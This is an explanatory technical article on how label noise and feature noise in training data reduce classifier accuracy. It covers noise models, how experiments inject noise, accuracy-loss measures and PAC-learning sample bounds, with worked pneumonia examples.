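# How label noise and feature noise in training data lower classifier accuracy

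## What label noise and feature noise are and how experiments add them

A classifier is a program that assigns things to categories, such as emails to spam or not spam, or patients to ill or well. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns a rule for categorizing new examples from ones whose categories somebody has already recorded. These recorded examples contain mistakes because nurses mistype readings, sensors drift, and doctors make wrong diagnoses, and the algorithm has no direct way to tell which entries are wrong. Researchers call such mistakes noise, and since the 1980s they have been measuring how much it lowers accuracy.

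A training example consists of features, which are the measurements that describe it, and a label, which is the category recorded for it. Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong label, and feature noise means that some of the measurements are wrong. Older papers call these class noise and attribute noise. Label noise has received most of the attention. *Noise Models in Classification* (Sáez, 2022) reviews 72 procedures for simulating noise, of which 75% corrupt only labels, 22% corrupt only features, and two corrupt both.

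### A small medical example

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier for pneumonia and has six invented patients to learn from.

| Patient | Temperature (°C) | Oxygen saturation (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.2 | 90 | pneumonia |
| B | 38.8 | 91 | pneumonia |
| C | 39.0 | 93 | pneumonia |
| D | 37.1 | 98 | no pneumonia |
| E | 38.9 | 97 | no pneumonia |
| F | 36.8 | 96 | no pneumonia |

These records are the training set. An algorithm that picks the simplest rule fitting them would predict pneumonia whenever oxygen saturation is below 95%. To measure how well the rule works, the hospital needs a test set of patients whose records were not used in training. If the rule gives the right diagnosis for 90 out of 100 such patients, its accuracy is 90%.

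If a clerk mistakenly records patient C as free of pneumonia, the training data has one wrong label. The cut that best separates the two groups then falls between 91% and 93%, so the rule becomes "below 92%", and future pneumonia patients with a saturation of 92%, 93% or 94% go home untreated.

If C's label is corrected and the error is instead a feature value, with the digits of patient E's saturation swapped so that 97 becomes 79, a single threshold on either measurement no longer fits all six records. An algorithm that tolerates one misfit can keep the 95% rule and lose no accuracy on new patients, but one that fits every record has to add an exception. That exception might be "below 85%, predict no pneumonia", which would apply to the sickest people on the ward. This is overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data, including its errors, at the expense of accuracy on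 new data.

Some surprising records are correct, though. If 70% of patients with a certain temperature and saturation have pneumonia, then the class probability of pneumonia for those features is 0.7, and a rule that predicts pneumonia for all of them will be wrong about the other 30% even if the data are perfect. The Bayes classifier always predicts the most probable class, and no classifier can have a lower error. Label noise comes on top of this unavoidable error. In *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) distinguish a patient's true class from the observed label, and label noise changes only the label. They also warn against identifying label errors only by how unusual a record looks, because a mislabelled example looks ordinary where the classes are equally probable, and a correct record of a rare case may look very strange.

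### What the chance of a label error depends on

The noise rate, written η, is the probability that a label differs from the true one. Frénay and Verleysen sort label noise into three categories by what this probability depends on. Each category also has a descriptive name that is easier to remember.

Symmetric label noise has the same η for every example, whatever its class or features. Frénay and Verleysen call this "noisy completely at random". When there are more than two classes, researchers usually also assume that an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong classes. Frénay and Verleysen compare this to flipping a biased coin to decide whether the label is wrong, then rolling a fair die to pick the wrong class. Slips in data entry and communication, such as an accidental click on a spam filter's feedback button, probably come closest to this pattern. Frénay and Verleysen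 cite estimates that around 5% of entries in real databases, across all fields, contain encoding errors when no specific measures are taken to prevent them. Purely symmetric noise is probably uncommon in practice, but it is appealing because it is easy to produce and analyse.

With class-conditional label noise, η depends on the true class and on nothing else ("noisy at random"). Medical case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not, supply a good example. The reliable test may be a biopsy, which is too invasive or expensive to perform on healthy volunteers, so doctors give the volunteers a weaker test and make more mistakes about them. A table called the transition matrix describes such noise completely. It has one row for each true class, and each row adds up to 1:

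| True class | Recorded as pneumonia | Recorded as no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No pneumonia | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The overall noise rate is the average of the error rates of the classes, weighted by how common each class is:

η = Σ (share of class y) × (error rate of class y)

If half the patients have pneumonia, this matrix gives η = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 6%. If one in ten has it, the same error rates give η = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 2.8%. This is why *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters* (2021) treats class distribution as a separate experimental variable. An overall rate can also hide a high error rate in a small class. If a class makes up 2% of the data, nine in ten of its labels could be wrong and add only 1.8 percentage points to η.

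Instance-dependent label noise, which Frénay and Verleysen call "noisy not at random", is the most general kind. The chance of an error depends on the example's features and may also depend on its class. Examples that resemble another class are easier to mislabel, as when a speech recogniser confuses two words that sound alike. Experts are also less reliable on kinds of cases they have rarely seen. Many human labelling errors seem to be instance-dependent. The labeller may lack a test result, or the task may be partly a matter of opinion. For example, specialists reading electrocardiograms seldom agree on exactly where a signal pattern begins and ends. An average noise rate is a poor description of such data, because η can be close to zero overall while errors are concentrated in one region.

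Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, so readers who compare papers have to check the procedure behind each name. Sáez found "symmetric" and "uniform" used for two different procedures, and "asymmetric" for several. He also separates out a fourth category, "noisy partially at random", for label errors that depend on the features but not on the class. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses Frénay and Verleysen's terms but applies "noisy at random" to random instance-dependent errors and reserves "noisy not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

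Diochnos distinguishes random noise, which corrupts examples by chance, from deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a fixed limit. Findings about random noise therefore don't necessarily apply to poisoning.

### How experimenters corrupt features

In *Tackling the problem of classification with noisy data using Multiple Classifier Systems*, Sáez, Galar and colleagues (2013) attribute wrong feature values to faulty sensors, transmission limits, irregular sampling and transcription errors. Some authors also count missing values as feature noise. Sáez and colleagues leave them out, which is reasonable because missing values are easier to spot than wrong ones.

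Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary data set contains, so researchers take an existing one and add errors of their own. For features there are two standard recipes. Random replacement selects a given percentage of the examples for each feature and overwrites the value with a random draw from the feature's whole range:

new value ~ Uniform(min, max)

Gaussian perturbation keeps the old value and adds a random error, with small errors more likely than large ones:

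new value = old value + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, k²(max − min)²)

Sáez and colleagues set k to one fifth. For temperatures from 36 to 41 °C, the standard deviation is then one degree, so about two thirds of the errors would change a reading of 38 to a value between 37 and 39. Random replacement could change it to anything from 36 to 41. On average, a Gaussian error of this size moves a value by 16% of the range, while random replacement moves it by 25% to 50%, depending on where the value started. Gaussian noise imitates slight imprecision and random replacement imitates garbage values, so the same percentage of corrupted values damages the data much more under random replacement.

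Experiments that add Gaussian noise can also differ in how they scale it and how they apply it. Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, give the example of a value of 14 in a variable that runs from 10 to 85. The 14 may become 55 if the noise scales with the variable's range, but the result will mostly lie between 10 and 18 if the noise scales with the value itself. They scaled the noise to the range and replaced the old value with the Gaussian draw, whereas Sáez and colleagues added the draw to the old value.

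Experimenters must also decide which features to corrupt. They can corrupt one feature or all of them, and Quinlan's 1986 study of decision trees did both. When they corrupt all of them, they usually select a new set of examples for each feature, so patient A may get a wrong temperature and patient D a wrong saturation. This method assumes that features interact only weakly, an assumption made more for convenience than from evidence. Sáez lists alternatives for cases where it fails: corrupting every feature of a selected example at once, changing all examples slightly to imitate a faulty automatic instrument, or giving each feature its own error rate. Other procedures move a value to the opposite extreme of its range or change only the examples near the boundary between classes.

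### What "20% noise" can mean

The noise level, which is the percentage an experimenter reports, is often higher than the noise rate. The difference depends on details that papers tend to mention only briefly.

Take an experimenter who selects 20% of the labels and replaces each with a class drawn at random. If the draw includes the original class, some labels come back unchanged. With c classes the original returns once in every c draws, so a noise level ρ gives

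η = ρ × (1 − 1/c)

When an experiment redraws 20% of the labels uniformly from all classes, some labels keep their original class, so only 10% of the labels change with two classes and 18% with ten. If the draw excludes the original class, the full 20% change in both cases. Sáez found both procedures in use under the name "symmetric".

Another scheme, pairwise noise, corrupts only the largest class. KEEL's *Class Noise data sets*, part of a public repository that many experiments draw on, use this scheme. At a level of x%, each example of the largest class has an x% chance of carrying the label of the second largest. All other classes keep their labels, so the overall noise rate is always lower than x%. The scheme is meant to reflect real data, where people tend to confuse particular classes with each other. The table gives the expected overall noise rate at a reported level of 20% for two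 well-known data sets and an imaginary one. Iris describes 150 flowers in three equal classes, and Pima describes 768 people, 500 in one class and 268 in the other.

| Procedure at a level of 20% | Pima (2 classes) | Iris (3 classes) | Ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a different class | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Replace with any class, original included | 10% | 13.3% | 18% |
| Pairwise, largest class only | 13.0% | 6.7% | 2% |

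So "20% noise" can mean that anywhere from 2% to 20% of labels are wrong, and even the order of the procedures changes from one data set to the next. At higher levels, the choice of procedure can determine whether the labels carry any information. With two classes and a noise level of 50%, flipping every selected label makes half the labels wrong, which leaves no information in them. If the draw may return the original label, a quarter are wrong and a classifier can still learn plenty from them. Published descriptions do not always make clear which procedure was used. Sáez and colleagues write that a selected label is replaced by "another one from the M classes", which could mean either. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, an overview by the research group in Granada to which Sáez belonged, uses the wording "from the other classes", which excludes the original.

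Feature noise has the same problem. KEEL's *Attribute Noise data sets* come with a warning that the real percentage of noise may be lower than the stated one, because a random draw sometimes returns the original value. This hardly matters for a temperature recorded to several decimals, but it halves the noise in a yes/no feature.

Percentages of label noise and feature noise are not comparable with each other either, because label noise is a percentage of the examples and feature noise is a percentage of the values in each feature. At 5% feature noise, the share of examples with at least one value selected for noise is 1 − 0.95^m, where m is the number of features. That share is 19% for Iris, which has four features, and 95% for Sonar, another data set in the repository, which has 60.

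### Noise in training data, in test data or in both

Where the experimenter puts the noise matters as much as how much there is, since each placement answers a different question.

| Training data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | How accurate is the classifier without added noise? |
| Noisy | Clean | How much does noise harm what the algorithm learns? |
| Clean | Noisy | How well does a soundly trained classifier cope with bad input in use? |
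| Noisy | Noisy | What accuracy can users expect if the errors never go away? |

Nettleton and colleagues use the example of a sensor to explain how noise can differ between training and testing. Engineers train the classifier in a controlled setting, on real data that includes any background errors from the sensor. In the field, the sensor may deteriorate permanently or pick up temporary interference. The study tests all nine combinations of three feature noise levels in training (0%, 10% and 50%) and the same three levels in testing.

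This grid makes sense for feature noise. Wrong labels in the test data, however, don't change the classifier's predictions and only make the measured accuracy less reliable, as label errors in the test sets of popular benchmarks do. Experiments on label noise therefore normally use a clean test set, meaning one without added errors.

Sáez and colleagues followed a typical procedure. They added noise to a copy of each data set, then split the original and the copy into the same five parts. They trained the algorithm on four parts of the noisy copy and tested it on the remaining part, taken from the original. They rotated the parts until each had served as the test set, and repeated the process five times with new splits. Applying four kinds of noise at ten levels, from 5% to 50%, to each of 40 data sets produced 1,600 noisy data sets.

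### Measuring the loss

The accuracy after training on the original data is the clean baseline. The usual measure of damage is the share of that baseline which disappears:

relative loss of accuracy = (A₀ − Aₓ) / A₀

Here A₀ is the accuracy without added noise and Aₓ is the accuracy at noise level x, both measured on the same clean test data. Sáez and colleagues tested C4.5, a widely used program that builds decision trees (classifiers in the form of a branching series of questions). Its accuracy averaged 82.96% on the original data and 79.97% with 20% uniform label noise, a drop of 3.0 percentage points and a relative loss of 3.6%. They report a relative loss of 3.78% because they computed the loss for each data set and then averaged the 40 results.

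Relative loss can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier that scores 60% with or without noise has a relative loss of zero, while one that falls from 90% to 85% has a relative loss of 5.6% but is still much better. For such comparisons, SCI2S recommends a second measure, the equalized loss of accuracy, which is (100 − Aₓ) / A₀. Lower is better, and the first classifier gets 0.67 and the second 0.17. The SCI2S overview also describes a measure that uses the error of the Bayes classifier as its baseline. This measure would be ideal, but it requires knowing the true class probabilities, which in practice restricts it to artificial data.

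Theorists often call a method noise-tolerant only if, given enough data, it is as accurate on clean test data after training on noisy data as after training on clean data. Such a method can still lose a lot of accuracy when the training set is small. Losing little accuracy in every experiment does not prove that a method is noise-tolerant.

All these measures share a weakness, because the baseline may already contain noise. Sáez and colleagues call their original data sets noise-free only because they added no noise to them, and they concede in a footnote that the data may contain noise that can't be quantified. Suppose a two-class data set already has 5% wrong labels and an experimenter flips a random 20% of all labels. This corrects one in five of the existing errors, which leaves 4%, and corrupts one in five of the correct labels, which adds 19%. The real noise rate is then 23%, while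 the supposedly clean baseline and the test set each have 5% wrong labels. Nettleton and colleagues avoided this problem for one of their data sets by generating its 210 examples from fixed rules, so they could be certain it contained no errors at the start.

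## What random label flips do to learning in principle

A classifier that misjudges 5% of patients will appear to misjudge 23% when scored against records in which a random 20% of the labels are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to adding random flips to a data set that already contains errors. Most of the theory of symmetric label noise starts from this calculation. With enough data, a learner can in principle overcome any noise rate below one half.

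### Why the ranking of classifiers survives

Take two classes, symmetric noise at rate η, and a classifier with true error e, meaning its error measured against correct labels. Its prediction disagrees with the recorded label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − e). When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. So

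disagreement = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e

With e = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the first case contributes 4% and the second 19%, for a total of 23%. The table shows the same calculation for other classifiers and noise rates.

| True error | Disagreement at η = 0.2 | At η = 0.4 | At η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% | 50% |

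As long as η is below 0.5, a classifier with a higher true error also disagrees more with the noisy labels, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same. But the gaps between their error rates are multiplied by 1 − 2η. A difference of 5 percentage points becomes 3 points at η = 0.2 and 1 point at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the gaps vanish, and above that the ranking reverses.

With unlimited data, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees least with its data will therefore choose equally well with or without the noise. Diochnos points out that this holds even if none of the available rules is perfect. The noise also leaves the Bayes classifier's predictions unchanged. Where the probability of pneumonia is 0.7, the probability that the recorded label is pneumonia is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 at η = 0.2, which is closer to 0.5 but still above it.

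With c classes, the gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − ηc/(c − 1) instead, because a wrong prediction can now also disagree with a wrong label. This factor stays positive until η reaches (c − 1)/c, so with ten classes the ranking stays the same at any noise rate below 90%. If an experimenter redraws a share ρ of the labels from all the classes, including the original, the factor is 1 − ρ.

The argument extends to some other ways of scoring a classifier. Learning algorithms usually minimise a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. A loss is symmetric if adding up a prediction's penalties under every possible label gives the same total for every prediction. Counting errors meets this condition because any prediction is wrong for all labels but one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates a result of Ghosh and colleagues that,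 with unlimited data, a classifier that is optimal for a symmetric loss on noisy labels is also optimal on clean ones. Many popular losses are not symmetric, and convex losses can fail even under purely random flips.

### How many more examples a learner needs

In a finite sample, a worse rule can make fewer errors than a better one by chance, and this is more likely when their expected error rates are close. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated how much data makes this unlikely.

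Suppose a learner chooses among N rules, one of which, the target, is always right. In probably approximately correct learning, the learner must find a rule whose true error is below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. On clean data it can choose any rule that fits (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples perfectly, because a rule with an error of ε or more has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m examples. For 1,000 rules, with ε and δ both at 5%, the learner needs 199 examples.

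With noisy labels even the target does not fit perfectly, so Angluin and Laird's learner takes the rule with the fewest disagreements. This meets the same standard if the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The proof starts from the identity above. A rule is bad if its true error is at least ε. On average, the target disagrees with a share η of the labels, and a bad rule disagrees with at least η + (1 − 2η)ε. At η = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, that is 20% for the target and at least 23% for a bad rule. If every rule's disagreement rate in the sample is less than 1.5 points (half the gap) from its average, the target will be below 21.5% and every bad rule above it. The rule with the lowest rate in the sample therefore can't be bad, though it may not be the target.

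Hoeffding's inequality covers the accuracy of the measurement. The chance that the average of m independent yes/no observations misses its expected value by ξ or more is at most 2 exp(−2mξ²). Setting ξ to half the gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2, gives

chance of mismeasuring one rule ≤ 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2)

The second tool is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of N things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Multiplying the last expression by N, requiring the result to be at most δ and solving for m gives Angluin and Laird's bound. If η is unknown, an upper limit on it can be used instead, but the learner then collects more examples than it needs.

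Noise affects the bound only through the factor (1 − 2η)^−2. The factor is squared because halving a gap quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. The last column continues the example with 1,000 rules.

| Noise rate η | Sample-cost factor (1 − 2η)^−2 | Examples in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,478 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 13,246 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 23,549 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 52,984 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 211,933 |
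| 0.45 | 100 | 847,731 |

Going from 10% to 20% noise less than doubles the amount of data required, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. The number of rules matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. Having a million rules instead of a thousand would raise the requirement by about 65%. For infinite families of rules, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm. This is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, and it equals 1 for rules such as "predict pneumonia below some oxygen saturation".

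In the first row of the table, where there is no noise, the bound requires 8,478 examples, while the simpler argument for clean data required 199. The excess comes from the proof, which measures every rule separately and so has a factor of 1/ε² where clean data needs only 1/ε. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound from Laird's 1987 doctoral thesis that depends on 1/ε.

Comparing a bad rule directly with the target shows why this is possible. The two make the same prediction on most examples, and there a wrong label counts against both or neither. Only the examples on which they differ matter, a share of ε or more, and on those the target loses a point only if the label is wrong. The bad rule can tie or win only if at least half of these labels are wrong. Working this through gives

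m ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

which is 1,101 examples at η = 0.2 instead of 23,549. The same thing happens in a broader setting. According to *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022), Massart and Nédélec proved in 2006 that learning can be faster when class probabilities stay away from one half. Symmetric noise around a perfect target fits that description, since the recorded label has probability η or 1 − η everywhere.

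No learning method can remove the noise factor of (1 − 2η)^−2. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to infinite families with VC dimension d. Minimising disagreements needs on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the noise rate η and one half, and no method can do significantly better. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same noise factor even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states.

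For a data set of fixed size, the tighter bound implies that label noise increases the error a learner can guarantee by the same factor as it increases the number of examples needed, apart from logarithmic terms. If some amount of clean data guarantees an error of 1%, the same amount with 20% of the labels flipped guarantees about 2.8%.

### Estimating the noise rate from the data

The learner can count disagreements without knowing η. It needs η, or an upper limit on it, only to decide when it has enough examples, and Angluin and Laird show that it can get such a limit from the noisy data. On average, the target rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with at least as many. The lowest disagreement rate among all the rules therefore estimates η.

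Nobody knows in advance how precise the estimate has to be, because η could be very close to one half. Their algorithm therefore guesses 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample. In round r it measures every disagreement to within 2^−(r+2), and it stops when the lowest one is below the current guess by at least that margin.

Suppose the true η is 0.2. In the first round, the guess is 0.25 and the margin is 0.125, so the algorithm stops only if the lowest disagreement falls below 0.125, which is unlikely. In the second round, the guess is 0.375 and the margin is 0.0625. The target's disagreement is now at most 0.2625, well below the threshold of 0.3125, so the algorithm returns 0.375 as its upper limit. With Diochnos's version of the sample sizes, the two rounds take 1,896 examples for 1,000 rules and δ = 5%. The limit is loose, and using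 0.375 instead of 0.2 raises the sample-size factor from 2.8 to 16.

All this depends on the target being among the rules. If the best available rule has a true error of 5%, the lowest disagreement at η = 0.2 is 23%, and the learner will estimate the noise rate as 23%. The lowest disagreement would also be 23% if the labels were clean and the best rule were wrong 23% of the time. Disagreement alone cannot distinguish wrong labels from a poor choice of rules, or from patients whose measurements leave the diagnosis uncertain.

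Current methods replace this assumption with a weaker one, that each class has some anchor points, which are examples whose features leave no doubt about the true class. For example, suppose every patient with a saturation below 80% has pneumonia. If the records list 20% of these patients as healthy, then the error rate for pneumonia patients is 20%. In practice, the anchor points aren't labeled as such. The usual method trains a model to estimate the probability of each recorded label, finds the example with the highest estimate for a class, and uses the model's estimates for the other labels on that example as the class's error rates.

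A bad estimate at a single point can spoil the result. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) notes that the error of such pointwise estimates shrinks no faster than n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of examples, d here is the number of features, and α describes how smoothly the class probability varies. With ten features and α = 1, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

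For each class, their own method learns to pick out a group of examples most likely to have that label, subject to a minimum group size, and then counts the labels in the group. With this method, the random part of the error halves whenever the data quadruples, regardless of the number of features. In tests on Letter and MNIST, two standard character-recognition datasets, the error of the anchor-point method levelled off as the sample grew, while that of the new method kept falling in parallel with the error of a reference method that started from the true rates.

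The estimated flip rate remains biased if no group is pure. If 5% of the purest group belongs to the other class, the count gives a flip rate of 23% when the true rate is 20% (η = 0.2), and more data will not correct the error. De Juan and colleagues show how large the bias can be for a given impurity, but the impurity depends on true classes that nobody has observed.

### When the other assumptions fail

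Angluin and Laird's guarantee also requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong. Their counterexample has two kinds of case, a and b, both truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, while kind b makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. The correct rule, which calls everything positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements would therefore tend to pick the wrong one, even though the average noise rate is below one half, and more data would make that mistake more likely.

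Errors can also occur in batches even when their rate is the same everywhere, as when one clerk miscodes a whole day's admissions. The identity then holds on average, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the individual labels. A hundred labels that go wrong together contain much less information than a hundred that go wrong separately, so the bound is too optimistic. Errors chosen by an adversary are worse, and in several models no learner can get its error much below the noise rate (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025).

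Even completely random flips can mislead a learner that has too little data. For example, a rule with a true error of 10% might differ from the target on ten examples in a sample of 100. Without noise, the target always fits the sample better. With noise, the worse rule fits at least as well about 3% of the time at η = 0.2 and about 37% of the time at η = 0.4. If there are hundreds of such rules, one may well fit the noisy labels better than the target even at η = 0.2. This is how label noise leads to overfitting. In the extreme case, a family with a rule for every possible labelling of the sample always contains one that matches every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

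This may partly explain why the C4.5 trees in Sáez and colleagues' experiments lost 3 percentage points of accuracy at a noise level of 20%, when in theory there should be no loss with enough data. Their data sets were finite, and C4.5 does not search all possible trees for the one with the fewest disagreements.

If the target is missing from the family, the rules keep the same ranking, but learning is slower. Two imperfect rules can have almost the same error and still differ on many examples. Rules that are wrong 20% and 21% of the time may differ on as many as 41% of examples, and each of those examples adds random variation to the comparison. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) covers this case. With n examples, VC dimension d and failure probability δ, the excess error over the best available rule shrinks as √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), and no algorithm can do better in general. Halving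 the excess therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much, and the 1/ε² in Angluin and Laird's original bound is about right.

### Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements

So far the learner has had unlimited time to compare rules. A checklist rule predicts an illness only if the patient has every item on a list. With 30 possible items there are 2^30 checklists, or about a billion. Because the sample bound depends on the logarithm of that number, it is only about 54,000 examples at η = 0.2 with the same ε and δ as before. Collecting that many examples is feasible, but comparing a billion rules on them takes a lot of computation, and each further item doubles the work.

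On clean data, a learner can take a shortcut and keep exactly those items that every ill patient has. The shortcut fails on noisy data because one healthy patient recorded as ill can remove several necessary items from the list. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the checklist with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method.

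Their proof translates one of those problems into patient records. The problem is to find the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network of n points. Each point becomes a checklist item, together with one patient recorded as ill who lacks only that item. Each link becomes n + 1 identical patients recorded as healthy, who lack only the two items at its ends. A checklist with neither of those items would get all n + 1 wrong, whereas a checklist of all n items gets only the n ill patients wrong. The best checklist must therefore include an item from every link, and it gets one ill patient wrong for each item it includes, so its items are the smallest set of points that touches every link.

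The difficulty depends on the family of rules. If a rule may depend only on how many symptoms a patient has, not on which ones, the learner can group the records by that number and take the majority label in each group. Diochnos shows that this minimises disagreements in a single pass through the data.

Finding the checklist with the fewest disagreements is hard, but Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can avoid this problem by testing each item separately. To test whether fever belongs on the list, the learner looks only at patients without a fever. If fever is a true requirement, none of them is ill, and the records list a share η of them as ill because of errors. If half of them are ill, the identity gives a recorded share of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% at η = 0.2, and the learner can tell that fever does not belong. Thirty items need thirty such tests. The resulting checklist may not have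 the fewest disagreements, but its true error is below ε with high probability. The method also works when each item is a choice among a few alternatives, such as "fever or chills".

Other families of classifiers also have efficient methods. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) gives an efficient method for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, when a margin of width γ separates the true classes. If the noise rate is at most on the order of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/(γ²ε) examples, the same as the best methods on clean data.

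*Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* (Aslam, 1995) describes a more general solution due to Kearns. The learner uses only averages over the data, as in the fever test, not individual labels, and a program can estimate these averages from noisy examples. Nearly every algorithm that theorists had devised for clean data can work this way.

The known exception is parity rules, which depend on whether the number of "yes" answers to some chosen set of questions is odd or even. They are easy to learn from clean data, but Kearns proved that averages are not enough to learn them. When labels are randomly flipped, a modest number of examples is still enough to identify the right parity rule, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. Diochnos calls finding one a central open problem. Most researchers believe the problem is hard, and several cryptographic systems depend on it being hard.

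## Label errors that depend on the class or the example

Symmetric label noise pulls every class probability towards one half, so the more probable class still gets most of the labels. Errors that fall more heavily on one class pull the probabilities towards some other value, and the less probable class can get most of the labels. More data does not help, because the learner just estimates the wrong probabilities more precisely.

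### How unequal error rates move the threshold

Let η₊ be the share of pneumonia patients whom doctors record as free of pneumonia, and η₋ the share of other patients whom they record as having it. Among patients with the same features, a share p really have pneumonia. The records list a patient as ill in two cases. Either the patient is ill and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η₊)p, or the patient is well and the label is wrong, which has probability η₋(1 − p). Adding the two gives

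recorded probability = (1 − η₊ − η₋)p + η₋

With enough data, a learner that minimises disagreements with the records predicts pneumonia wherever the recorded probability is above one half. In terms of the true probability, that means wherever

p > (1/2 − η₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

If the two error rates are equal, this threshold is 1/2, the same as for the Bayes classifier. If η₊ = 0.4 and η₋ = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.4p + 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

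| True probability of pneumonia | Recorded probability | Bayes classifier predicts | Learner predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | no pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | pneumonia | no pneumonia |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | pneumonia | pneumonia |

The learner gets the prediction wrong for every patient whose true probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the loss in accuracy depends on how many such patients there are. If true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Bayes classifier would be wrong 25% of the time and the learner 31.25%. Half of all patients would have pneumonia, so the overall noise rate would be 30%. Symmetric noise at the same rate would not lower accuracy with unlimited data.

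Milder noise moves the threshold less. With the error rates from the case-control example, 10% and 2%, it rises only to 0.545.

The formula holds only if η₊ + η₋ is below 1, which Diochnos gives as the usual condition for class-conditional noise. If the rates add up to exactly 1, every patient has the same recorded probability and the labels are useless. One rate can exceed one half under this condition, but a learner that simply counts disagreements with the recorded labels then predicts the same class for every patient. With η₊ = 0.6 and η₋ = 0.1, the threshold is 1.33, so the learner never predicts pneumonia, even for patients who certainly have it.

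The labels still contain the information in that case, since the probability of being recorded as ill rises from 10% for patients who are certainly well to 40% for those who are certainly ill. If the two error rates are known, a learner can use this information by moving the cut-off on that probability from 1/2 to (1 − η₊ + η₋)/2, which is 0.25 here and 0.4 in the earlier example. This is one reason researchers put so much work into estimating the transition matrix.

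### Why separable classes escape

If the features completely determine the class, every true probability is 0 or 1. With η₊ = 0.4 and η₋ = 0.2, the corresponding recorded probabilities are 20% and 60%. These lie on either side of one half, so no patients fall in the band where the learner goes wrong. The same is true whenever both error rates are below one half. With more than two classes, this result requires the correct label to remain the most common recorded label within each class.

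This protection assumes that the learner has a perfect rule available. If every available rule makes some mistakes, missing a pneumonia patient raises the expected number of disagreements with the records by 1 − 2η₊ = 0.2, because the patient's record is wrong 40% of the time and then agrees with the mistake. A false alarm raises it by 1 − 2η₋ = 0.6. A false alarm therefore counts three times as much as a missed case, matching the 3-to-1 odds at a threshold of 0.75.

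For example, one rule might miss 4 pneumonia patients in every 100 people, while another raises 2 false alarms. The first adds 0.8 disagreements with the training labels per 100 records and the second adds 1.2, so the learning algorithm selects the first rule even though it makes twice as many errors.

### When every example has its own error rate

Massart noise is a form of instance-dependent noise in which each label flips with a probability η(x) that depends on the example's features x but never exceeds a bound η_b below one half. Symmetric noise is the special case where η(x) is the same for every example.

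For patients with features x, the recorded probability is (1 − 2η(x))p + η(x), which is above one half exactly when p is. Massart noise therefore leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, even where the classes overlap. This requires the error rate to be below one half for every kind of patient, which Angluin and Laird's example with 60% wrong labels violates. It also requires patients with the same features to have the same error rate whatever their true class. Otherwise the threshold shifts as before, by a different amount for each kind of patient.

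Learning can still be harder than under symmetric noise, because a mistake on example x adds only 1 − 2η(x) to the expected disagreements, which is less where labels are noisier. Suppose one rule is wrong about 5% of patients, all with perfect labels, while another is wrong about 20% of patients, all from a group in which 40% of labels are wrong. The first adds 5 disagreements per 100 records and the second adds 4. If no better rule is available, the learner will choose the second rule, even though its error is 20% and the first rule's is 5%. Symmetric noise cannot cause this, because under it every mistake adds the same amount.

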